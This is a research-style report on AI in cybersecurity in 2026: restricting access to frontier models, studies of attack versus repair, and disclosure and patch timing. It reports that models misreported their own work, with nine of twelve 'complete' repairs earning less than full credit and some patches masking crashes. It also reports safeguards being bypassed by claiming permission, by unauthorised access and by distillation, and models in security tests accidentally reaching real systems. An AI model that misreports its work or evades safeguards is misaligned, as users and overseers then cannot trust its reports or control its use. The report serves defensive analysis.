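Suppose an attacker would wait an average of six months for an open-weight model, a year to obtain a vetted user's account, and two years to steal the weights. These invented figures give rates of 2, 1 and 0.5 a year, or 3.5 in total, so the average wait for whichever comes first is about 3.4 months. If the developer made theft impossible, the wait would rise only to four months. If it also stopped all misuse of accounts, the wait would be six months. The developer could not lengthen it further, because the release of the open-weight model depends on another company.

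Commey's formula assumes that substitutes appear at random and that each group finds its own. Open-weight models have instead arrived at fairly regular intervals, and each release reaches every group with suitable hardware at once. The recent lags also suggest that Commey's assumed average wait for skilled attackers, more than a year, is too long. Even with an unlimited window, an average wait of five months would reduce the chance of finishing the work first from 81% to about 63% for the software company in the earlier example, and from 51% to 29% for the hospital.

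ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* describes an NCSC assessment that only highly capable states have the resources to build their own AI models for cyber attacks. Other groups would have to use models made by others.

Stealing a copy of Mythos would give an attacker more than hacking an account would, because Anthropic couldn't monitor or withdraw the stolen copy. The thief would still need powerful hardware to run it. Because the thief would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that no theft had happened.

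Another route is distillation, which means training a copy on a hosted model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at building exploits. This hypothesis is plausible because nobody can collect exploits as training examples from a hosted model that refuses to write them. Filters on a public model might therefore slow down its imitators as well as its users.

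In April 2026, AW Signals cited a TechCrunch story that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a restricted model. The newsletter argued that such a leak made promises of careful restriction hard to defend. Its summary doesn't explain how the users got in or what they did.

Telling a hosted model that you have permission is the simplest route and the best documented. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies did this, as researchers at OALABS learned from his working files, which he kept on a hacked server he was using for his attacks. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the same server, which revealed his full name and where he had studied, yet he didn't need a stolen model or an intermediary.

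### What attackers have done with AI in 2026

That case shows that AI can make an unskilled attacker effective, but one case can't show how common such attackers are. The NCSC judged in its earlier assessment that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to research vulnerabilities, study victims, write malware and deceive people. It expected AI to improve existing methods before creating new ones.

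The wave of attacks that many people feared after April hadn't arrived by autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), although the Linux kernel project had just patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned that an unprecedented rise could come within months.

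The quiet summer may not show that restriction worked, even though K3.1 Pro's weights weren't available until November. Attackers could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, from August, and there was still no visible surge in attacks by early November. They may have needed more time to learn how to use it, or victims may not yet have noticed the break-ins.

Attackers may also have had little use for new flaws. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests over the summer, they too used basic methods in most cases, such as reusing exposed passwords. Restricting access to Mythos does little to protect a company whose passwords are exposed online.

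### Whom restriction delays

Restriction probably delays the most capable states least, because they can build or adapt their own models and have the best chance of stealing someone else's. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*, a law firm's summary of a warning from the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also predicts that the most advanced AI attacks will remain concentrated among such states. This is a serious weakness in the case for restriction, because RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's chief executive attributed that share of attacks to hostile states. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, which suggests that even capable states may not have caught up yet. States without a strong AI industry are probably in much the same position as criminals.

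Organised criminals can rent hardware and buy stolen accounts, but few could train a leading model, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a fair guide to how long restriction delays them. For a model like Mythos, that was probably about half a year. Criminals may need a few more weeks to build a harness, or could start sooner if they can buy access through someone else. The delay is useful if software makers use it to fix the flaws that such a model would find, but it doesn't protect a hospital from older flaws that criminals can already exploit.

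Restriction could delay unskilled attackers longest because they have the fewest alternatives. Many can't set up a large open-weight model and need a service that does most of the work. Filters on public models matter more for stopping them than the vetting of Mythos users, because they would use services open to anyone. Fable's filters might have stopped the hacker in the OALABS case from getting exploits written. Such filters protect less now that Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro as a hosted service. When AISI tested K3.1 Pro through an online interface, the model never refused, though most of its attacks failed.

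## Whether the same AI is better at attacking or at repairing

Once attackers have a model as good as the defenders', who benefits depends on whether the model speeds up attack or repair more. Suppose that without AI, thieves would need 20 days to build an exploit for Parcel's flaw, and the volunteers would need 20 days to release a tested patch. A model that cuts both times to 10 days gives neither side an advantage. If it cuts the thieves' time to 2 days and the volunteers' to 10, the thieves have a working exploit for 8 days before any patch exists.

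Landolt and colleagues assumed that the newest model helps attackers more, but they relied on estimates from their GPT-5.1 panel. Two of the game's designers, Christoph Landolt and Mario Fritz, have since joined a study that measured how well AI can both attack and repair software.

### Five programs without published answers

Most security tests use flaws that are already public, often along with their fixes, so a model may have seen the answer in training. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of the patches it checked, which AI agents had written for an older test, closely matched the original developers' patches.

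*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using five software environments with no published solutions. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They made the fifth by altering a protocol.

Each flaw had separate attack and repair tasks with a three-hour limit. Seven AI systems, each a model with a harness, tried both tasks, with and without hints about where in the code to look. Fixed grading programs, not AI judges, gave each result a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A patch also had to keep the software's normal functions working.

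| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | Repair |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | Repair |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | Attack |

Scores were on average 0.16 higher for attacking than for repairing, and in two environments no system earned any credit for a repair. Hints about the flaw's location raised the average repair score in three environments and made no difference in the other two.

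An attack score of 0.5 and a repair score of 0.5 aren't equal achievements, because attacks and repairs are graded on different criteria. Some of the variation between environments may therefore come from the grading. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, so their results can't show how often attack scores exceed repair scores in software generally.

A separate comparison covered two cryptographic environments, which test weaknesses in encryption methods and the protocols that use them. Repair scored higher than attack in both, by 0.60 and 0.20. In one group of tasks involving weak algorithms, no system scored any points for attack, while repairs averaged 0.75, probably because a defender can replace a weak algorithm with a standard one, but an attacker has to work out how to break the weak one. The same model may therefore help defenders more in one kind of software and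 attackers more in another.

### The 209 published flaws

Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 published memory flaws. More than half were the same type as Parcel's, where a program reads past the end of the data it should use. The attack and repair tasks came with the same crash report. An attack passed if it reproduced the observable signs of an exploit, and a repair passed if the patched program could be built and no longer showed those signs.

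| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

The 209 flaws came from only 46 code repositories. Flaws in the same repository may resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than 209 unrelated flaws would be. To account for this in the intervals, Heldt and colleagues drew 46 repositories at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 100,000 times, and each interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

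For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the whole interval is below zero, so the lead for attack is unlikely to be due to which repositories were sampled. The result for GPT-5.3-Codex is inconclusive because its interval includes zero. Its 14 extra repairs are compatible with a sizeable lead for repair, no difference, or a small lead for attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than the older GPT-5.3-Codex in the same harness, but only three more repairs. That fits the GPT-5.1 panel's guess that recent progress had helped attackers more, though two models from one company are little evidence of a trend. The repair test was lenient, because a patch could pass even if it broke something else in the program. A stricter test would probably have made attack look stronger relative to repair.

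The results behind these averages vary widely by type of flaw. Twenty of the 209 were use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 and repaired 11.

### Open-weight and closed models

Three of the seven systems in the nonpublic tests used open-weight models: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and promised to release its weights the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks it second among open-weight models. Heldt and colleagues tested a version labelled 0902, which may differ from the published weights.

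| Model | Weights | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.8-Max 0902 | Open | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| OpenAI model through Daybreak Blue | Closed | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 0.044 | 0.217 |

All three open-weight models did much better at attack than at repair. Opus 5, which is closed, did too, so publishing a model's weights can't explain the difference. The other closed systems did slightly better at repair, mainly because their attack scores were so low.

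Safeguards may have lowered those scores. Heldt and colleagues excluded provider-blocked requests from the cryptographic comparison, but they mention no such exclusion for the five nonpublic environments, so a refusal there could have been counted as a failed attack. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost no advanced attack requests, and its attack scores were identical with and without Daybreak Blue. This would be expected if the model refused because of its own training, which Blue doesn't change.

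Other results suggest that refusals are only part of the explanation. According to OpenAI, Blue does reduce refusals for the newer GPT-6 Sol, yet in a separate experiment using that model with Blue, 17 attacks in the same environments averaged only 0.12. Some safeguards remain even after approval, so they may still have lowered that average. A cleaner test would turn the safeguards off for every model, as *CyberBinGym* (2026) did through trusted-access programs for its main attack experiments.

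If refusals did lower the scores, GPT-5.6 Sol is a safer product than its underlying abilities would suggest. Ordinary customers get a model that may help more with repair than with attack, but a thief who gets around the safeguards may get one that is much better at attacking.

For Parcel's volunteers, the repair scores matter more, and GLM-5.3 had the highest of the seven. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in *SecProbe* (2026), a test of repairs to AI-written programs, though both completed less than 30% of their runs. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and repair flaws that the researchers had planted in real open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 42% of attempts, and Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro in about 45%. The four best systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64% to 67%. A volunteer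 can do useful repair work with an open-weight model, but would probably do better with one of the leading closed ones.

### Repairs that stop only one exploit

Running an exploit shows whether it works. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that a patch can't be confirmed the same way, because it may block one exploit and leave others open. Suppose an AI system sees Parcel leak memory when a two-letter message has a stated length of 5,000 characters, and it patches Parcel to reject any stated length above 4,999. The patch blocks the test message, but a thief who states a length of 4,000 may still get the password.

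Heldt and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in 524 intervals in which the software hadn't changed between tests, the original exploit had failed, and they had results for at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). Some intervals came from unfinished work, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches. The result does show that passing the original test is weak evidence of safety.

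The researchers also had AI attackers and defenders take turns on the same software. The attacker could read each patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code. But a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the software, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The result is better evidence that the defender rarely produced a complete repair than that the attacker kept finding new ways in.

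Users can't rely on a model's report that a repair is complete. In a sample they audited, Heldt and colleagues had scores from the nonpublic tests for 12 repairs that a system had reported as complete. Nine of the 12 had earned less than full credit.

Shen and colleagues measured how much testing a patch only against the original crash overstates success. They gave 11 AI systems 213 repair tasks, each with an input that crashed the program. They then tried variations of that input to see whether the flaw could still be triggered, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests. On average, 83.1% of the AI patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. For the best system, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%.

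Of that system's patches that stopped the original crash but still failed, half added a check near the crash and left the underlying mistake in place. Another system avoided a crash by deleting a feature that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task barely helped, increasing Codex's success rate only to 61.5%.

These tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose correct fix lay outside the code named in the crash report. But their tests missed some bad patches, and their review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed left part of the cause unfixed.

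An AI can repair more programs if it gets several attempts. In *CWE-bench*, Opus 5.5 repaired 67% of the programs per attempt and 79% at least once in four attempts. The researchers had a grader to identify the successful attempt, but Parcel's volunteers would have to work out which of four patches was right.

People write incomplete patches too. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw in the data software InLong that was disclosed in 2023. The official fix left a related route open. Some AI-written patches closed it, although nobody had told the models to look there. InLong's developers released a patch for that route in June 2026.

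### Other tests of both abilities

Earlier paired tests were more favorable to defenders. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for, from 25 real systems. OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model patched 90% and exploited 47.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Each had up to three attempts.

The harness had a large effect on this result. With a simpler custom harness, o3 patched only 35% and exploited 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex's code-editing tools made it better at repair. Codex also refused 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the custom harness, but still exploited more flaws. Tools and refusals can therefore change the apparent balance between attack and repair even when the model stays the same.

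*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 flaws. Given a crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, the models produced passing patches for 83% to 87% of the flaws. When they had to find and trigger a flaw on their own, they succeeded in only 40% to 68% of tasks. This gap doesn't show that AI is better at defence, because defenders have to find flaws too, and crashing a program is usually easier than taking control of it. Once a model had triggered a flaw, it produced a passing patch at least 92% of the time, but Shi and colleagues counted some shallow patches as successes.

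*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI attackers and defenders in a live contest. Defenders patched 54.3% of their targets, while attackers gained initial access to 28.3%. The defenders' lead disappeared when their repairs also had to meet operational constraints. Researchers have also run paired tests of attack and repair on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The newer *SEC-bench Pro* scores only attack, although the original SEC-bench included repair. The best system solved 58% of the *SEC-bench Pro* tasks.

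The strongest recent models are not clearly better overall at repairing flaws than at attacking them. The older results that favored repair depended heavily on the tools used and the scoring method, and stricter checks reject many AI patches. Two of the three models tested on the 209 published flaws did better at attack than at repair, and attack results were also better in three of the five nonpublic environments.

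None of these tests measures whether users install the patched software. An exploit that succeeds in a test may already work against a real server, but a successful patch protects users only after the software's maker releases it, which can take a long time, and they install it.

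## How disclosure and patch timing affect the risk of attack

Someone who finds Parcel's flaw must decide when to tell the volunteers and when to tell everyone else. Economists were studying this choice two decades before AI could find such flaws. Their answers depend mainly on how soon somebody else finds the same flaw and how quickly users install the patch.

### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate publication

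Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built the economic model on which Landolt and colleagues later drew. In it, a coordinator who knows about a flaw gives the software's maker a protected period before publishing it, and the maker chooses when to release a patch. Writing a patch quickly costs more than writing it slowly, so a maker under no pressure takes longer than its customers would like. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently also grows every day. The best protected period is therefore shorter than the maker would choose, but not zero.

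Publishing flaws immediately seems to pressure companies into fixing them. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) describes an empirical study by Arora and others in which immediate publication made companies more likely to release a patch and to release it sooner, but also led to more attacks.

In another model that Ozment describes, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, no single deadline suits every flaw. The right length depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software. If several companies' products contain the same flaw, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will fix it. For example, Parcel's volunteers might release a patch on day 30, but one of the two device manufacturers that use their code might never add it to its devices.

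*Network security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) focuses on users, who are protected by a patch only if they install it. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, so a water company that doesn't install Parcel's update is worse off than if the volunteers had said nothing, unless attackers already knew about it.

Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for zero-days. If searching is hard, a published patch reveals a flaw they would probably never have found. AI makes searching easier, so on this reasoning it strengthens the case for disclosure, provided that enough users install the patches.

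### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether well-meaning researchers should be looking for flaws in the first place. Suppose a researcher finds one that nobody else knows about. If she discloses it, attackers will use it against people who haven't patched, doing damage *P*. If she keeps quiet, an attacker may find it with probability *p*. That attacker does some damage *S* in secret, and once the flaw comes to light the public damage *P* follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

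*p*(*S* + *P*) > *P*.

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if *p*, the chance that someone else will find the flaw, is above 80%. Rescorla thought it was usually far lower. He looked at flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and couldn't rule out that people were finding them at a constant rate, as if the supply were endless. Even with assumptions that favored disclosure, he estimated that the half-life of a flaw was about 2.5 years. If a program has a vast number of flaws and people find them in random order, two people will rarely find the same one.

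Delaying disclosure has some value even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. Rescorla calculated that, with future losses discounted at 3% a year, disclosing a flaw is justified only if discovery by an attacker would be about 12% more harmful than disclosure by a researcher. At a 12% discount rate, the threshold rises to about 52%. He doubted that the difference was even 10%, because somebody usually notices secret attacks before long.

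He acknowledged that his data had a serious weakness because he couldn't measure how much effort people put into searching. If twice as many people were looking and found the same number of flaws, the remaining flaws were getting harder to find. Ozment collected cleaner data on one version of OpenBSD and found signs that its supply of flaws was shrinking, though a later and larger analysis showed a slower decline. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied the Chromium and Firefox browsers, also concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any.

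Firefox may soon provide a better test of whether the supply of flaws can be exhausted. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that number falls while stronger models keep searching, Firefox is probably running out of flaws that AI can find. If each new model finds another few hundred, Rescorla's pessimism about exhausting the supply will look more justified than it has for years.

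AI affects his inequality in both directions. It raises *p*, because attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves. But it may raise *P* too, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit before most users have installed it. In the example above, doubling *P* raises the threshold for disclosure from 80% to 89%. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw.

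### How often two people find the same flaw

Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) tried to estimate how often such coincidences happen, using records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. Ozment had earlier studied the same question using Microsoft's security bulletins, and had checked with the people credited that they had worked separately.

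The think tank RAND studied zero-days that a private group had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found fewer than 1% of them after 90 days.

| Study | Flaws counted | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws from 2002–04 with a credited finder | 7.7% before the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws in several products | 12.7% overall: Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9% |
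| RAND | Zero-days that a private group held between 2002 and 2016 | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |

These percentages measure different things. Ozment's figure of 7.7% leaves out 106 flaws for which Microsoft credited nobody, and including them would lower it to 4.9%. RAND could count only discoveries that became public, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. Herr and Schneier's *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) explains that Herr and colleagues had to correct their first version because they had counted duplicate reports generated automatically by Google's testing system and repeat reports from the same person. None of the studies could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rates were probably higher.

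The first reason Ozment suggested for why two people might find the same flaw was that they use similar tools. This applies to AI. In 2004, two researchers might have read different parts of Parcel's code with different ideas about what to look for. Today both may ask the same model to check the whole program, and it may show both of them the missing length check. Searching is also cheap enough that many more people can try.

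Maintainers noticed the effect in early 2026. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted in Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He said most reports were now correct and the list was getting duplicates every day, which had "never happened before". In late April Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote on a mailing list that independent groups were reporting the same AI-found flaws while the details were still secret. By then Jacob Bachmeyer was arguing on that list that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public.

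This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the Linux list received one duplicate a day among five to ten reports, the share was 10% to 20%, close to what Herr and colleagues found for browsers and Android. Their duplicates could be months apart, however, whereas Tarreau's arrived close together. The people who sent Tarreau's duplicates were also all trying to get the flaw fixed. Attackers with the same models could presumably find the same flaws, but duplicate reports don't show how many they have found.

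The effect on disclosure can be worked out for Parcel with some invented numbers. Suppose the volunteers need 45 days to patch the flaw if they face a deadline, and take 120 days if they don't. Nobody is safe before the patch. Suppose also that the next person to find the flaw is always a thief, which was Rescorla's worst case, and that the chance of this happening is the same each day. If that chance is *r* and the patch takes *T* days, a thief knows about the flaw before the patch for an average of

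*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* days.

| Policy | Thief finds 5.7% of flaws a year | Thief needs 30 days on average | Thief needs 5 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, patch on day 45 | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Keep secret with a deadline, patch on day 45 | 0.2 days | 22 days | 40 days |
| Keep secret without a deadline, patch on day 120 | 1.2 days | 91 days | 115 days |

If attackers rediscover flaws at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, keeping a flaw secret adds little risk, even when the maker is slow to patch it. If they need only 30 days on average, letting the volunteers take their time is twice as bad as publishing at once. The deadline gives the best result in every column, but it saves only five days when attackers are very fast. The calculation ignores that, after publication, the hospital would also know to switch Parcel off until the patch arrives. Bachmeyer's position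 is therefore reasonable if attackers rediscover flaws within days, but probably too drastic if they need a month.

### How soon attackers strike

Time-to-exploit matters more once a patch is out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from the security company Mandiant, estimates that the mean time-to-exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came an average of one week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and fell below zero in 2024, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026).

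Attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, and the mean time-to-exploit leaves those out, so it does not show that attackers exploit a typical vulnerability a week before its patch. Even among exploited flaws, a few very early attacks can make the mean negative. If attackers first used eight of ten flaws five days after the patch and the other two 55 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though users had five days to install the patch for eight of the flaws. Kutscher gives no median, which would show whether attackers first exploited most of the flaws in Mandiant's data before or after their patches.

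The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on a list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The means are much higher than the medians because some vulnerabilities reach the list long after publication.

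Rapid7's plus five and Mandiant's minus seven don't contradict each other. CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack, so the attack came before the listing and perhaps before the flaw was published. Rapid7's figure, which covers only listed flaws, could also have fallen partly because CISA heard about attacks sooner or listed flaws faster.

Rapid7 also counted newly published severe flaws, those scoring 7 to 10 on the standard ten-point scale, that attackers had definitely exploited. The count roughly doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, but these were still a small share of all severe flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten new critical flaws, those scoring 9 or higher, per day between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 3,650 a year. Since severe flaws also include those scoring from 7 up to 9, the 146 were at most 4% of the year's severe flaws, and probably a good deal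 less.

People who quote the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication often confuse exploited flaws with all flaws. If a security company reports that 30% of exploited flaws were used that early, that comes to 44 of Rapid7's 146, or not much more than 1% of all severe flaws. Someone who repeats the figure as "30% of vulnerabilities" overstates the share at least 25 times over. A small share can still do great harm, because one flaw in a widely used product may expose thousands of organisations.

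Faster patching also can't stop break-ins that don't involve a vulnerability. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 25% of Rapid7's. In 44% of Rapid7's cases, they logged in with a valid account that had no second login check. These percentages describe organisations that called in one of the two companies, so they may not hold for a small town council.

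### How much of the change is due to AI

AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's figure. The mean dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and at least 63 days of that drop had happened by 2024, when the best models were much worse at building exploits than those of 2026. An increase in zero-day attacks would have been enough to lower the mean. Suzu Labs cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, nearly half of them in products for businesses. Skilled groups, including spies, were using such flaws long before AI could help.

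Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, although attackers were using AI for parts of their work. Rapid7 attributes more of the faster pace to AI, but it also found no change in attackers' aims or sophistication, and its figures don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. The 2025 data support, at most, the conclusion that AI helped some attackers do familiar things faster.

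AI's effect on the discovery of flaws is clearer in the 2026 data. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 new critical flaws a day between April 1 and May 18, about twice the earlier rate. They warn that such counts also rise as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws, and seven weeks is a short period. But neither the industry nor the number of people looking is likely to have doubled in a few months, so AI probably explains much of the increase.

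Attacks still hadn't risen to match by early November, though some flaws are exploited quickly. Suzu Labs reports that in 2026 attackers were using a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, within 36 hours of its announcement. One such case is not enough evidence that the typical time has changed. For now, Project Zero's assumption that attackers can exploit a patch immediately is more a sensible precaution than a measured average.

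### What faster patching would change

Suppose Parcel's patch has a half-life of 30 days, meaning that half of the servers still vulnerable install it every 30 days. If the first exploit appears 60 days after the patch is released, a quarter of the servers are still exposed. Those servers take another 43 days on average to install the patch, so the average across all servers, including those already patched, is about 11 days of exposure.

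In general, with a half-life of *H* days and an exploit *x* days after the patch, the average number of exposed days per server is

(*H* / ln 2) × 2^(−*x*/*H*).

If the exploit comes before the patch, every server is exposed in the meantime, so those days are added in full.

| First exploit | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | 11 days | Less than an hour |
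| 30 days after | 22 days | Half a day |
| 1 day after | 42 days | 9 days |
| Same day as the patch | 43 days | 10 days |
| 7 days before | 50 days | 17 days |

An attacker who speeds up from 60 days to one nearly quadruples the exposure. Working on patches even faster gains the attacker little, because going from one day to zero adds only one day of exposure. Defenders can still reduce exposure substantially, even against a one-day attacker, since cutting the half-life from 30 days to seven lowers it from 42 days to nine.

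Installing patches faster can't remove the seven days in the last row. Suzu Labs argues from Mandiant's figure that organisations should move money from prevention to detecting intruders. That is good advice for zero-days, but a poor reason to neglect patching. A shorter half-life still saves 33 days in the same row, and most flaws are never exploited as zero-days.

A server may also be exposed for days and never be attacked. Users don't patch at a constant rate either. Rescorla noted that people fixed their machines faster when attackers were very active, as they were during the Code Red worm. Other machines never get the patch, perhaps because their owner has forgotten them or the manufacturer has closed down. If one in ten servers running Parcel is never patched, no half-life applies to those servers, and an exploit will keep working on them until someone unplugs them.

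### Shorter and longer deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic set deadlines for software makers, while CISA sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Who sets the deadline | What has to happen in time | Time allowed | Announced or proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | The maker patches the flaw | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
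| Anthropic | The maker patches the flaw | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| CISA | Federal agencies fix a flaw that attackers already use | Two weeks by default, as of May 2026 | Three days, under consideration in May 2026 |

CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports between researchers and software makers, was already using a 45-day disclosure period in 2000, with extensions for difficult cases. The 90-day norm came later.

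CISA's proposed change would cut the time agencies have to patch a flaw on its list of exploited flaws from two weeks to three days. If a flaw reaches the list five days after publication, which is Rapid7's median, an agency that uses all its time would patch it on day 8 instead of day 19. According to Suzu Labs, Reuters reported that officials were considering the cut because AI was shortening the time to exploitation. The evidence that AI is the cause is thin, but the case for the cut doesn't depend on it. Attackers are already using every flaw on the list, so waiting has no benefit except time to test the patch.

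The right deadline for makers to fix a flaw is harder to determine. Fixed deadlines caused a public quarrel in January 2015, when Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before the company's scheduled patch, as eWeek reported. For those two days, every user was exposed to a flaw whose details anyone could read. Google argued that holding every company to the same 90-day deadline would improve security. If it had given Microsoft two more days, other companies might have expected the same, and a deadline that moves whenever a company asks puts little pressure on companies to fix flaws quickly.

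Software makers may be slow to release patches because they need to test them. Ozment found that Microsoft had taken 758 days to patch one flaw, while the developers of OpenBSD said they could often release a patch within hours. He suspected that much of the difference came from testing, since Microsoft's customers run many more combinations of software that a patch might break. AI can shorten the time it takes to write a patch, but it is less clear that it shortens the testing. When Shen and colleagues checked patches written by AI, fewer than half passed every test.

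Rushed patches can also offset some of the benefit of a shorter deadline. Suppose makers use all the time they get, and a finder cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30. Users can be protected up to 60 days sooner, but this helps only if attackers already know about the flaw. Now suppose hurried patches break things more often, so users become wary of installing them and the half-life of unpatched systems rises from 30 days to 40. If an exploit appears one day after the patch, this adds about 14 days of exposure per flaw. The shorter deadline then reduces total exposure only if attackers already know of more than roughly a quarter of the flaws when the finder reports them.

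That would have been a bad trade under the old rediscovery rates. It may be a good one for flaws that any current model can find. If AI also helps makers test their patches, the half-life may not rise at all. Anthropic's argument for 30 days is therefore strongest for flaws that its models found easily. It is weaker for a flaw that took an expert and a restricted model several weeks to find, because few attackers could have found it.

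Maintainers can use duplicate reports to tell these cases apart. If Parcel's volunteers receive a second, independent report of the same flaw a week after the first, they have direct evidence that it is easy to find. They could then set a deadline close to the seven days that Project Zero's 2021 policy gave makers for flaws attackers were already using. If no one else has reported the flaw after a month, they could keep the longer deadline.

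## What happens to AI-found flaws before they are fixed

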